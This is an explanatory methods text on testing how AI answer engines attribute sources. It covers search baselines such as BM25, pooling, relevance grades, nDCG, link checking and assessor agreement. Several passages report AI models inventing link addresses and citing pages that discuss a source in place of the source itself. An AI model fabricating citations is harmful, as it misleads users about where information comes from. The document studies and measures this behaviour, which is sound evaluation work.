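The last step matters for real quotations too. The Tow Center put the data from its first study on GitHub, so an engine that searches for one of those passages today might find the answer key. To prevent a similar leak, Press and colleagues removed the paper containing each passage from the search results, because its bibliography would have revealed the answer.

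### Searching from a vague memory

All of this assumes the user has the exact words. In tip-of-the-tongue search, the user remembers an item only vaguely and cannot name it. TREC has run a track on this since 2023. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 622 queries over a collection of 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. One user was trying to identify an actor who had appeared in casino commercials and on a talk show with several women. The target was the article on Jerry O'Connell.

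The organisers took 172 queries from a website where people ask for help identifying films. They obtained another 150 by showing pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films to NIST's assessors. An assessor who recognised the subject but could not recall its name wrote a description, then read the Wikipedia article to check that it was the right one. Language models wrote the remaining 300 from summaries of Wikipedia articles. The organisers instructed the models to make the item hard for search engines to identify and suggested adding one or two false details.

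Systems returned up to 1,000 articles per query. The better of two baselines using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, had an MRR of 0.111. A system would get the same score by ranking the target first for 11% of the queries and not returning it for the rest. The target was somewhere in BM25's 1,000 results for 49% of the queries.

Systems that used language models did much better. The best run had an MRR of 0.626 and included the target for 91% of the queries. According to NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025), it used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to turn each query into a list of cues, searched by meaning rather than exact words, and reordered the results in two stages. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech system that combined several search methods and used Google's Gemini to reorder the results. Its MRR was 0.367.

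NIST's *Runs* describes another run from the same group that simply asked a language model for up to 20 Wikipedia titles. That run had an MRR of 0.279, more than twice BM25's, although its short lists contained the target for only 35% of the queries. Here the model's memory was more useful than a word search, so a low BM25 score does not mean a task is hard for a language model.

These results are also hard to interpret because the models may have memorized test data. Some of the film queries had been public since 2021, and TREC asked participants whether they were certain that no test data had been used to train their models. Participants said they were certain for only 11 of the 32 runs, two of which were baselines.

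### CiteME and later scores

CiteME is closer to what an answer engine does, because the system must find a paper and name it. The passages paraphrase or describe the cited paper instead of quoting it. Press and colleagues asked 20 experts to identify the papers cited in 100 of the passages, with two minutes for each. The experts were right 69.7% of the time and took 38 seconds on average. When a second expert tried some of the same passages, at least one of the two found the right paper in 93% of cases, so a person can find the answer to most of the items.

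Without search, the language models available in early 2024 scored between 4.2% and 18.5%, excluding GPT-4o, which was bound to fail because of the filter. Two versions of SPECTER, a system that compares the meaning of a passage with the titles and abstracts of papers, found none of the targets. Press and colleagues then built CiteAgent, which lets a model search an academic database and read papers. CiteGuard later added tools to search within the text of papers and request more of the surrounding passage. The table gives the best score for each model.

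| Model | No search | With CiteAgent | With CiteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 35.3% | 45.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.5% | 27.7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2% | 43.7% | – |
| o1-preview | 38.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 68.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the human experts. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shows how much they gained from better search tools but is weak evidence about current engines. The score for o1-preview is also less impressive than it looks, since the model could reach more than half of that score from memory.

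Press and colleagues read 50 of CiteAgent's failures. In half of them, it misread the passage, for example by searching for an author who belonged to a different citation. In 32%, it settled for a paper that roughly matched. In the other 18%, it named a paper that discussed the right one instead of the right one itself, which is a clear case of source substitution.

Some of the answers marked wrong were defensible, because several papers can often support the same scientific claim, even when the writer cited only one. Experts reviewed CiteGuard's suggestions and accepted those that supported the claim at least as well as the original citation. On exact matches, DeepSeek-R1 had beaten Kimi-K2 by more than eight points, but when acceptable alternatives counted, both scored 71.6%. In *ReCite*, a score combining precision and recall also rose, from 39% to 55%, when alternatives counted. A distinctive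 quotation largely avoids this problem, because only the original article and its copies contain the words.

### When simple search fails too

The argument that a wrong answer is inexcusable depends on the baseline finding the right one, so it does not work for CiteME if SPECTER is the only baseline. SPECTER scored zero, which makes the baseline gap for GPT-4o with CiteAgent minus 35 percentage points. The agent did better than SPECTER, but this gap does not show whether its wrong answers were excusable. SPECTER is also a poor stand-in for ordinary search because it ignores the full text of the papers and does not look for matching words.

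CiteAlign lies between CiteME and the Tow Center's second test. Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if at least one of three automatic queries returned the target paper in the first 20 results of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. This filter guarantees that a search can find the paper, but it is much looser than the Tow Center's. As a baseline, they searched for the first eight significant words of each passage and took the top result, which was right for 35.5% of the test items. GPT-5.4-mini, which could search and read over several steps, was right for 63.7%, and Google's Gemma 4 31B for 72.0%. The baseline gaps are about minus 28 and minus 37 points.

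An answer engine can fail easy items even when the gap is negative. Suppose a baseline solves 35 of 100 items and an answer engine solves 64. The engine might have solved 25 of the baseline's 35 and 39 of the other 65. Its 36 wrong answers would then include ten that a single search would have avoided and 26 on items that may have been difficult. These numbers are invented, because Choi and colleagues published only totals. A tester who records the baseline's result for each item can separate the two groups and apply the argument from easy tasks to the ten. The baseline doesn't help with the other 26, so the tester has to examine what the engine retrieved.

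## Choosing and running the search baseline

An item counts as easy only if the search baseline solved it, so the choice of baseline determines which wrong answers are inexcusable. A tester can run an exact-phrase or ordinary web search, or use BM25 or plain text matching on a fixed collection of documents. The web searches are closer to what a reader would do, but the tester has far more control over a fixed collection.

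### Web search

For an exact-phrase search, the tester puts the passage in quotation marks. According to Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes*, the results then include only pages that contain those exact words. If no page matches, the tester can count the empty result as an abstention, which is the correct response to a null item.

Exact-phrase search can also be unreliable. Google matches the version of a page it saved on its last visit. If the newspaper has edited the sentence since then, a search for the current wording will fail even though Google has indexed the article. Google can also match text that visitors do not see, such as an image's description.

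An ordinary search would probably still find the edited article, because Google also looks for related words. Google (2011) introduced a "verbatim" mode that switches off spelling correction, added synonyms and personalisation based on the sites a person has visited. Ordinary search is the best main baseline for a commercial answer engine because it is what most readers would use instead, but the tester cannot see its index or ranking method, or know when either has changed.

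Web searches are practical to run by hand. At one or two minutes each, one person can do 300 in five to ten hours. Automating them has become difficult. According to *Custom Search JSON API*, Google's service allows 100 free queries a day and charges $5 per 1,000 after that, but it is closed to new customers and ends on January 1, 2027. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* says that new search engines built with its tools can cover only sites the builder has chosen, up to 50 in the free version. Anyone who wants to search the whole web must apply, and heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that there are no public prices.

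Fifty sites would be enough for a test with 20 publishers. But a baseline restricted to those publishers' sites would have an unfair advantage, because it could never return a copy or a related article from another site.

### Searching a fixed collection

A tester who has the documents can rank them with BM25. Free software such as Anserini, a research toolkit built on the open-source search library Lucene, does this quickly. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, measured average times of 52 to 123 milliseconds per query on three news collections. Gathering the documents takes the most effort, because the collection must include many articles besides the targets or the search will be too easy. With this method, the tester controls every setting and can repeat the search exactly. A success shows only that the passage leads to the article within that collection,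 so the tester still has to check that the page can be found on the web.

Plain text matching is simpler still. A program such as grep lists every file that contains a given string. It has no ranking and almost no settings, but it misses a passage if even one character differs, such as a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one. It is therefore more useful for checking null items and finding duplicate articles than as the main baseline.

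Text matching can do much more when a language model chooses the strings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools like grep to answer a set of difficult research questions. It answered 80% correctly, compared with 69% when it used a search method based on meaning, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. This setup is too sophisticated for a search baseline because the model plans the searches and interprets the results.

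### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 adds up a score for each query word that a document contains. In Lucene's version, each word contributes:

IDF × tf / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

where

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.
- tf, or term frequency, is the number of times the word appears in this document.
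- L is the length of this document, and Lavg is the average length in the collection.
- k1 and b are settings that the tester chooses.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rarer words more weight. Suppose the collection has a million documents. A word found in 300,000 of them has a weight of ln(1 + 700,000.5 / 300,000.5), or about 1.2. A name found in only 20 has a weight of ln(1 + 999,980.5 / 20.5), or about 10.8. Other things being equal, matching the name adds about as much to the score as matching nine of the common words, so a passage with an unusual name is usually easy to trace.

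The "1 +" in the IDF formula keeps the weight above zero. The original BM25 formula omits it and gives the common word a weight of about 0.85. The original weight is negative for a word that appears in more than half of the documents, so a document would lose points for containing that word.

The rest of the formula deals with repetition and length. In a document of average length, the part in brackets equals 1, which leaves tf / (tf + k1). If k1 is 0.9, a word that appears once scores 0.53 times its IDF, and a word that appears ten times scores 0.92 times, which is less than twice as much. If k1 is 10, the two figures are 0.09 and 0.50, so repetition matters much more.

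The setting b controls how strongly BM25 adjusts for document length, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose a word appears once in a document of average length and ten times in a document ten times as long, so it is equally frequent in both. With Anserini's defaults of k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the short document scores 0.53 and the long one scores higher, at 0.71, only because it is longer. With k1 = 10 and b = 1, both score 0.09.

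### Why the settings matter

This advantage can ruin the results in a collection with some very long documents. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that usually take many searches to answer. The benchmark's collection has about 100,000 web documents, averaging about 7,800 tokens (words or parts of words) each. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote the queries and answered the questions, using one search method at a time.

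With BM25 at its default settings, the model answered 25.9% of the questions correctly, the worst result of the five search methods. ColBERTv2, which compares the meanings of individual words, was the best method on whole documents, at 48.1%. The researchers then changed how they ran BM25.

| What BM25 searched | k1 | b | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 0.9 | 0.4 | 25.9% |
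| Whole documents | 3.8 | 0.87 | 44.3% |
| Whole documents | 10 | 1 | 50.6% |
| First 512 tokens of each document | 0.9 | 0.4 | 51.3% |
| Passages of up to 250 words | 0.9 | 0.4 | 57.2% |

The values 3.8 and 0.87 came from work on a different collection, so 44.3% is a fair score, and it moves BM25 from last place to third. The researchers chose 10 and 1 by trying many combinations on the same 830 questions, and they advise caution when comparing the 50.6% with other methods. The last row doesn't have this problem. With short passages, BM25 beat all four other methods on its default settings.

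Search researchers have known for years that a badly run baseline can make a new method look good. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, found that dozens of experiments published between 1998 and 2008 reported improvements, yet there was little evidence that search on TREC's standard collections had got better. For example, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short paper on the same survey, report that on one TREC collection the free search system Terrier scored higher than all but four of the results researchers had published since its release in 2005.

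Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, made the same complaint about research on neural networks. One paper at the time reported an average precision, which measures ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.2971 for its best neural model. Lin reached 0.2973 by carefully tuning BM25 and an older technique that adds words from the top results to the query. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked 109 papers that had used the same collection. In 36 of them, the baseline was worse than the median system in TREC's 2004 evaluation.

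In *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), Lin soon withdrew his scepticism about neural networks because they had progressed rapidly. The warning about baselines still holds, because even a very good method can look better than it is when compared with a poor one.

A weak baseline favours the answer engine being tested in two ways. It shrinks the baseline gap, and it moves items that a competent search would have solved into the difficult group, where the engine's errors seem excusable. The BM25 scores from TREC's tip-of-the-tongue track may come from a weak baseline. According to TREC's *anserini-bm25* (2025), the organisers ran one of the baselines with default values, and Wikipedia articles vary a lot in length.

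Tuning the baseline on the test items is the opposite mistake, because it fits the baseline to those items and exaggerates the gap. The tester should choose the settings on separate practice items and then keep them fixed. Tuning may make little difference for news articles. Lin's tuned BM25 had an average precision of 0.2528, and Kamphuis and colleagues got 0.2531 on the same collection with the default settings.

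The tester also needs to report how the baseline was set up, not only the name of the method. *Toward Reproducible Baselines* (2016) cites an earlier study that found large differences between four systems that all supposedly used BM25. The exact formula is probably not the reason, since Kamphuis and colleagues found no significant differences between eight versions of it when they kept everything else the same. They note that ordinary choices, such as which common words to ignore, often matter more.

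How BM25 treats the query can also affect the results, especially when the query is a whole excerpt. In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025) at first failed to reproduce the published BM25 scores for BRIGHT, a benchmark with long questions. They found that the benchmark's creators had applied BM25's weighting to the words of the query as well as to the documents. Doing so raised the average score for ranking quality from 13.7 to 14.8 out of 100, and the score on one set of programming questions from 4.3 to 7.9. The technique had little consistent benefit on five other benchmarks, so testers need not adopt it, but they should state which version they used.

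BM25 is a strong baseline for quotations even without such refinements, because the query is copied from the article it should retrieve. *ReQA* (2019) cites earlier work showing that BM25 is hard to beat when the people writing the questions already knew the answer, and quotations are the extreme case of this.

### Filter or control

A tester can use the baseline as a filter, keeping only the items the baseline solves, or as a control, running it on every item and measuring its error rate. The Tow Center used Google only as a filter.

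Suppose a tester draws 300 articles at random, takes an excerpt from each, and runs both systems on every excerpt. The numbers here are invented.

| | Engine right | Engine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Baseline wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 165 | 135 | 300 |

When the baseline is used as a control, it gets 200 of the 300 items right (67%) and the engine gets 165 (55%), so the baseline gap is 12 percentage points. When the baseline is used as a filter, only the 200 items it got right remain. It therefore scores 100% on them, while the engine scores 60%, and the gap grows to 40 points. Filtering removes all 100 of the baseline's errors, including 45 items that only the engine got right.

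The same thing happens with any numbers. Let p be the share of all items that the baseline solves, a the engine's accuracy on those items, and c its accuracy on the rest. Then:

Gap with a filter = 1 − a

Gap with a control = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × c

The control gap is never larger than the filtered gap. The two are equal only if the baseline solves every item, or if the engine solves exactly the items that the baseline solves.

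A filter can even create a gap between two equally good systems. Suppose both are right on 70% of items and their errors are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the items the first system gets right, the first scores 100% and the second 70%. Filtering with the second system instead reverses this 30-point gap.

The filtered result is still useful. In the table, the answer engine got 80 of the 200 easy items wrong, a 40% error rate that the difficulty of the task can't explain. But that rate doesn't measure how much better the search engine is. The best practice is to run both systems on every item and publish all four counts, so that readers can calculate both the control gap and the error rate on easy items.

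If a tester has already filtered the items, perhaps to save the time of reviewing hundreds of difficult ones, running the baseline again on the day of the test will give it a real score. Some articles that were in the top three results a month earlier will have dropped out by then, though the score will still be too favourable.

### One answer from a list of results

To compare a search engine's list with an answer engine's single source, the tester needs a fixed rule for turning the list into one answer, and the simplest is to take the first result. The tester should settle some details before the test:

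- Skip advertisements and any summary written by AI.
- If an answer engine lists several sources, take the first one that it presents as the origin of the passage.
- Treat syndicated copies the same way for both systems.
- Compare only whether each system found the right article. A search result may not show a publication date, so it would be unfair to mark an answer engine down for a wrong date when calculating the gap.

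The first-result rule slightly understates the search engine's usefulness. A person who sees the right article in second place, with the matching words in bold, will usually click on it. The tester can allow for this by recording the first ten results and reporting S@3 alongside S@1.

Null items need separate treatment because an ordinary web search nearly always returns something. Under the first-result rule, the baseline would get almost every null item wrong, even though a user could see that the page did not match. The tester can either calculate the gap only on items that have a source or have a program open the first result and look for the passage, with the baseline abstaining if the passage is not there. This check uses no language model, but it makes the baseline stronger, so the tester has to adopt it before seeing any results and describe it in the report.

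### Matching access

Google may index pages that block an answer engine's crawler, as it did with the New York Times. The baseline gap then partly measures which system had permission to read the page. The tester can separate out this effect by grouping items according to whether their source pages block the crawler and reporting a result for each group.

On the day of the test, the tester saves each publisher's robots.txt file and notes whether it allows the baseline's crawler and each answer engine's search crawler. The tester then sorts the pages, mainly into those open to both the baseline and the answer engine and those open only to the baseline. Engines whose crawlers are not publicly known, such as DeepSeek and Grok in the Tow Center's second test, need a separate group.

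Suppose a test has 200 articles, 50 of which block the engine. The baseline finds 80% of both the open and the blocked articles. The engine finds 60% of the open articles and 20% of the blocked ones, or 50% overall. The gap is 20 points for open articles, 60 for blocked ones, and 30 overall. The 20-point gap is the fairest comparison of how well the two systems search. The 30-point gap is closer to what a user would experience, since the user gets a wrong answer whether the engine was blocked or searched poorly.

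These groups are based on permission, which can differ from an engine's actual access. An engine can sometimes identify an article it is blocked from crawling, as Perplexity did in the Tow Center's test, and a paywall can keep out a crawler that robots.txt allows. Using a baseline that shares the answer engine's index avoids some of this uncertainty, so Bing would be a better match than Google for Microsoft's Copilot. If testers can give the engine the baseline's own results, they can also look for the cause of each error.

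### Matching time and place

Search results change as new articles appear and search companies revisit pages. The tester should run each item on both systems on the same day, and within the same hour if the news is recent. Running items from different publishers in random order prevents an outage or update partway through from affecting only some publishers.

The tester should run both systems from the same country, in a browser with no search history, and either switch off the answer engine's memory of the user or open a new account. The match will still be imperfect, because the answer engine may run its searches from servers in another country.

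### Live web or frozen collection

The only way to test a finished product such as Perplexity is on the live web. The results then reflect what users get, but nobody can repeat the test exactly. Meng and colleagues also object that live search services do not reveal how they rank pages, which makes it hard to tell how much the search contributed to an answer.

A frozen collection solves both problems, but only for systems that let the tester choose the search tool. Searching it can also be too easy, because a few thousand articles contain fewer near-matches than the web does. BrowseComp-Plus addresses this by including, for each question, an average of 76 documents that look relevant but are not.

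Scores can vary even when the documents stay the same. Three studies ran gpt-oss-20b on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search method. It answered 34.6% of the questions correctly in one study and about 42% in the other two, which used newer versions of the software that runs the model. Limits on the number of steps also affect scores. Meng and colleagues stopped each model after 100 steps and counted unfinished questions as wrong. GPT-5.2 ran out of steps on 354 of the 830 questions and scored 45.1%, although it was right on about 79% of those it finished. The unfinished questions were probably harder, so 79% overstates its accuracy, but a tester who sets such a limit should report how often the system reached it.

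For most tests of commercial engines, a practical compromise is to search the live web and immediately save both systems' results, the target article, the baseline's first result and every page the engine cites. Nobody can rerun the searches from these copies, but other people can check the grades even after the pages have changed.

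## Judging the cited sources

Each run of a quotation test produces a list of links from the answer engines and another from the search baseline. The tester knows the target article, but some links will lead to copies of it, some will lead to other pages, and some won't work. Pooling, TREC's method for judging search results, lets an assessor judge each page once without knowing which system found it.

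### Pooling the links

In the earliest test collections, people judged every document for every query. Nobody can do that with a million documents, so TREC's assessors judge a selection. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, describe the steps:

1. Each participating group submits ranked lists of results, and NIST selects some lists from every group.
2. For each query, NIST takes the top results from every selected list, often the first 100.
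3. It merges these results and removes duplicates. The merged set is the pool.
4. Assessors judge every document in the pool.
5. NIST scores the systems from these judgments and treats any document outside the pool as not relevant.

The assessor should not know which system returned a document. NIST's slides on pooling show the pool sorted by document number, which hides both the system and the rank it gave the document.

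The tester pools the links that the answer engines cited with the baseline's top results, say the first ten. Other evaluations have mixed sources this way. RAGTIME, a TREC track on reports that AI systems write from news in several languages, pools documents from search systems with documents from report-writing systems. Hawking and Craswell describe studies that pooled the results of public search engines with those of TREC's participants and gave them all to the same judges.

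One web page can have several addresses, such as a mobile version or an address with a tracking code at the end, so the tester should follow redirects and strip the codes before removing duplicates. Stripping the codes also helps hide each link's origin from the assessor, because a code may contain the name of the engine that supplied the link. The assessor then grades saved copies of the pages in random order, while a separate file records which systems gave each link and in what position. Afterwards, a program copies each page's grade to every system that cited it.

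The pool for a known-item task can be small. If eight engines cite three links each and the baseline returns ten, the pool has at most 34 pages, and probably far fewer because several systems will have found the target. According to Hawking and Craswell, software can do much of the search for duplicates of the target. A program can search each saved page for the passage, and a person can judge the near-matches.

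An open question, such as how congestion charges have affected cities, may have hundreds of relevant pages. If the score depends on how many of them an engine found, the pool has to contain most of them, so the tester must take many more results from each system.

### What a pool misses

Some relevant documents never enter the pool. In 1998 Justin Zobel, a computer scientist, tested whether these omissions distort the scores on TREC's early collections. He took each list that had contributed to a pool, removed from the judgments the relevant documents that only that list had found, and scored the list again. The new score estimates what the system would have scored if it had been tested after the judging was finished.

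The differences were small, averaging 0.5% (3.5% at most) on the 1996 collection and 2.2% on the 1994 collection, according to Soboroff and Awad. Pooling missed relevant documents, mostly for topics that had many, but it missed them about equally for all systems, so the comparisons remained fair. According to a NIST slide, the quality of the judgments depends on how deep the pool is and how much the systems differ.

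Zobel's test can fail when the systems are too similar. If they all find the same documents, removing one system's unique finds changes almost nothing, even if the whole group has missed important documents. A tester who pools several answer engines that use the same search index could have this problem.

A later collection was much less fair to systems that had not contributed to its pool. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, studied a set of about a million news stories that TREC used in 2005. The pool combined the top 55 results for each topic from fifty lists. One system built its queries from words common in relevant documents from an earlier collection, instead of relying on the words in the topic's title. Of the 2,750 documents it contributed, about 405 were relevant documents that no other system had found for the pool.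 Its average precision was 0.266, slightly better than the median, but would have been 0.202 if it had not contributed.

The explanation was that documents containing the title words had filled the pool and crowded out other relevant documents. The number of such documents grows with the collection, so they take up more and more of a pool of fixed depth. A system that finds relevant pages with different wording gets no credit for them unless its own results were added to the pool. Hawking and Craswell mention an extreme case from 1999, when one group submitted its results late, so most of its documents had no judgments and its measured precision was very low.

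For an open question, a pool made only from BM25's results would share BM25's bias towards matching words, so the pool must also include every answer engine's links. If the tester adds another engine later, someone must judge its new links before scoring it. With a known-item task this takes a few minutes, and the grades for pages already in the pool remain valid.

### Grades for pages

TREC's original judgments had two levels, relevant and not relevant. At a meeting in April 2000, representatives of search companies, including Google's Larry Page, argued that judgments should have several levels. Hawking and Craswell give the example of a search for "space exploration". A news story about a probe to Jupiter is relevant, but most people would rather see NASA's home page.

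TREC's web track adopted a three-level scale the same year. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, Voorhees used the new judgments to examine whether the levels affected the comparison of systems. The ranking of the systems changed when only highly relevant pages counted, although she had expected no difference. A system that finds many loosely relevant pages is evidently not always the best at finding highly relevant ones.

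The levels should fit the task. RAGTIME's assessors grade a document as not relevant, topical, valuable or very valuable, and reserve the top grade for sources that a writer would cite early in a report. This works for open questions. In a quotation test, the important difference is between the original article and its copies, so a tester could use this scale instead:

- 3: the original publisher's page.
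- 2: an authorized copy, such as a syndicated version on another news site.
- 1: any other page that contains the quotation.
- 0: a page that does not contain it.

The syndicated copies of Texas Tribune articles that Perplexity Pro cited would get a 2. DMS Retail's plagiarised copy of the New York Times investigation would get a 1, and the Time article that ChatGPT cited for the Orlando Sentinel letter would get a 0. These grades apply only to the cited page, whereas the Tow Center labelled whole answers.

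Some cases need a rule in advance. If it is unclear whether a copy is authorized, a cautious rule is to give it a 1 unless the publisher lists the site as a partner or confirms the arrangement. A credit to the original publisher is some evidence of authorization, but a plagiarist can add one too. A publisher's homepage gets a 0 if the quotation is not on it, with a note that the engine found the right publisher. For a paywalled article, the assessor needs a subscription, since the free part may not include the passage.

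A link that leads to no page should have its own label instead of a 0. A page graded 0 exists, and the engine may well have retrieved it, so using the same grade for both would hide the invented links.

### Turning grades into a score

When an engine cites several pages, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) turns their grades into one score between 0 and 1. It gives more credit for higher grades and for placing good pages early:

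DCG = the sum, over all positions, of (2^grade − 1) / log2(position + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible list)

Grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1, 3 and 7 points. The formula divides these points by 1 for the first link, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third.

Suppose an engine cites three links with grades of 1, 0 and 3, and the pool contains no other page with a grade above 0. The first link contributes 1, the second 0, and the third 7 / 2 = 3.5, so DCG is 4.5. The best possible list would start with the original article and then give the copy, for a DCG of 7 + 1 / 1.58, or about 7.63. The score is therefore:

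nDCG = 4.5 / 7.63 ≈ 0.59

Another common version uses the grades as points, which would give 0.69 here, so the tester should state which formula they used. The score also depends on the pool. If another engine had found an authorized copy, the best possible list would include it too, and the same three links would score 0.48. The tester should therefore finish judging the pool before calculating any scores.

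For a known-item task, nDCG over a whole list can give odd results. With the same pool, an engine that cited only the original article would score 7 / 7.63, or 0.92, because it had not also cited the unauthorized copy. An engine that cited the original first and then nine unrelated pages would get the same score. Scoring only the first link the engine presents as the source works better. A grade of 3 then scores 1, a grade of 2 scores 0.43 and a grade of 1 scores 0.14. Publishing the number of answers at each grade is clearer still. nDCG is more useful for open questions, where a longer list of sources can be better than one source. nDCG cannot score a null item, because the best possible list has a DCG of 0.

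### Checking links

Before anyone can grade a page, the tester has to establish whether it exists. A tester can use much the same procedure as Rao and colleagues, with a browser check added:

1. Request the page with a program. If it opens, the link is live and an assessor grades the page. Some sites show a "not found" message on what looks to a program like a normal page, so a person should look at any page that lacks the passage.
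2. If the request fails, open the link in an ordinary browser, because many sites refuse automated visitors.
3. If the browser fails too, look up the address in the Wayback Machine. If there is a copy from any date, record the link as dead but once archived, and grade the copy.
4. If there is no copy, record the link as never archived.

The second step prevents many false alarms. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 links that their checking tool could not classify, and 89% led to a live page or to a working site that blocked access. Among links that had returned a refusal code, 99.7% did.

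A link that was never archived is probably invented, but the archive does not contain every real page. News articles are a particular risk because a publisher can move one before the archive saves a copy. The tester can search the publisher's site for the headline before concluding that the engine made up the address.

Rao and colleagues checked about 23,000 links from ten models and agents by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The links came from outputs that other researchers had collected for 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The table gives the results for six of the ten models and agents.

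| Model or agent | Links | Did not open | Never archived | Once archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

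The share of links that do not open is a poor measure of confabulation. OpenAI's research agent had more broken links than GPT-4o, but about two thirds of the agent's broken links had once worked. An engine can get such links from an outdated search index.

None of the broken links from the four OpenAI search models had ever been archived. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with the models writing addresses that did not come from their search results. An index that promptly drops dead pages would also explain why the models cited no links that had once worked, but it would not explain where the invented ones came from.

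The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight other models. The agents' average is misleading because most of their links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than the average for ordinary search models.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out links that sites refused to open. But nearly all the refused links they tested belonged to working sites, so leaving them out cannot have hidden many invented links. Gaps in the archive also push the rates up, so the true rates could be somewhat lower than the published ones.

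The same researchers checked 168,021 links from three newer models, which had answered questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the links did not open, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, so a test limited to one subject could make an engine look better or worse than it usually is. The researchers did not report how many of the failed links had ever existed.

Broken links may also become rarer without any improvement in attribution. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for checking links, the share of links that did not open fell below 1% for each model, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. But an engine could use such a tool to replace an invented address with a working link to the wrong article.

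### How far assessors agree

TREC normally assigns one assessor to each topic, and another person might judge the same documents differently. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) found that assessors disagreed substantially, but retrieval systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever judgments she used.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) compares her figures with its own. The overlap between assessors in her study was 0.36, meaning that both chose only 36% of the documents that either considered relevant. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.890. This means that about 94% of pairs of systems came in the same order in both rankings.

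Parry and colleagues had two new assessors judge each topic in a TREC collection from 2019, and found an overlap of only 0.15. The queries came without a description of what the user wanted, so the assessors had to guess. The ranking of systems was still stable, with a tau of 0.897, although some models did much worse under the new judgments. The researchers suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some models to one set of opinions. They also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, and estimated that a reasonable upper limit for nDCG on the first ten results was about 0.81. The best systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80, so further gains might only reflect a closer fit to the original assessors' preferences.

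A strict assessor can lower every system's score without changing the ranking, so a stable ranking does not mean the scores are stable. This matters for tests of answer engines, which usually report an error rate as well as a ranking.

In a quotation test, assessors will probably agree on nearly everything, because they are mostly checking whether a page contains certain words. Their main disagreements will be about which copies are authorized. For an open question, the tester should write down what counts as a relevant page before judging begins. In both cases, two assessors should grade the same sample of pages independently, and the tester should publish how often they agreed.

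### Judging whether a page supports a sentence

Someone may also need to judge whether a cited page supports what the engine wrote. TREC has done this since 2024 in a track on retrieval-augmented generation, a general term for systems that retrieve documents and use them to write an answer. The assessor compares one sentence with one passage that it cites and chooses a level:

- Full support: the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
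- Partial support: it supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support: it supports none of it.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and calculates two scores. Weighted precision is the total weight divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total weight divided by the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none. The total weight is 1.5, so precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. An engine loses precision when it cites pages that don't support its sentences, and recall when it leaves sentences uncited.

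A sentence could have up to 20 citations, but the assessors only had time to judge the first. Even so, scoring 45 systems on 36 topics took about 11,000 judgments.

Soboroff and Awad explain that TREC deliberately does not check whether a sentence is true or whether some other document supports it, so a true sentence with a bad citation counts as unsupported. This suits a test of citations, but a low score on this scale does not show that the answer was false.

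### Language models as assessors

Thakur and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, make the same judgments. On 22 topics where the human assessors did not see its labels, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. That is somewhat better than chance on a three-level scale, since labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 34% of the time.

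GPT-4o labeled 18% of the pairs "no support", compared with 35% for the human assessors. But its ranking of the systems was similar to theirs, with a tau above 0.79.

On another 14 topics, the human assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have influenced them, and the topics were different, so the increase does not show that their judgments improved.

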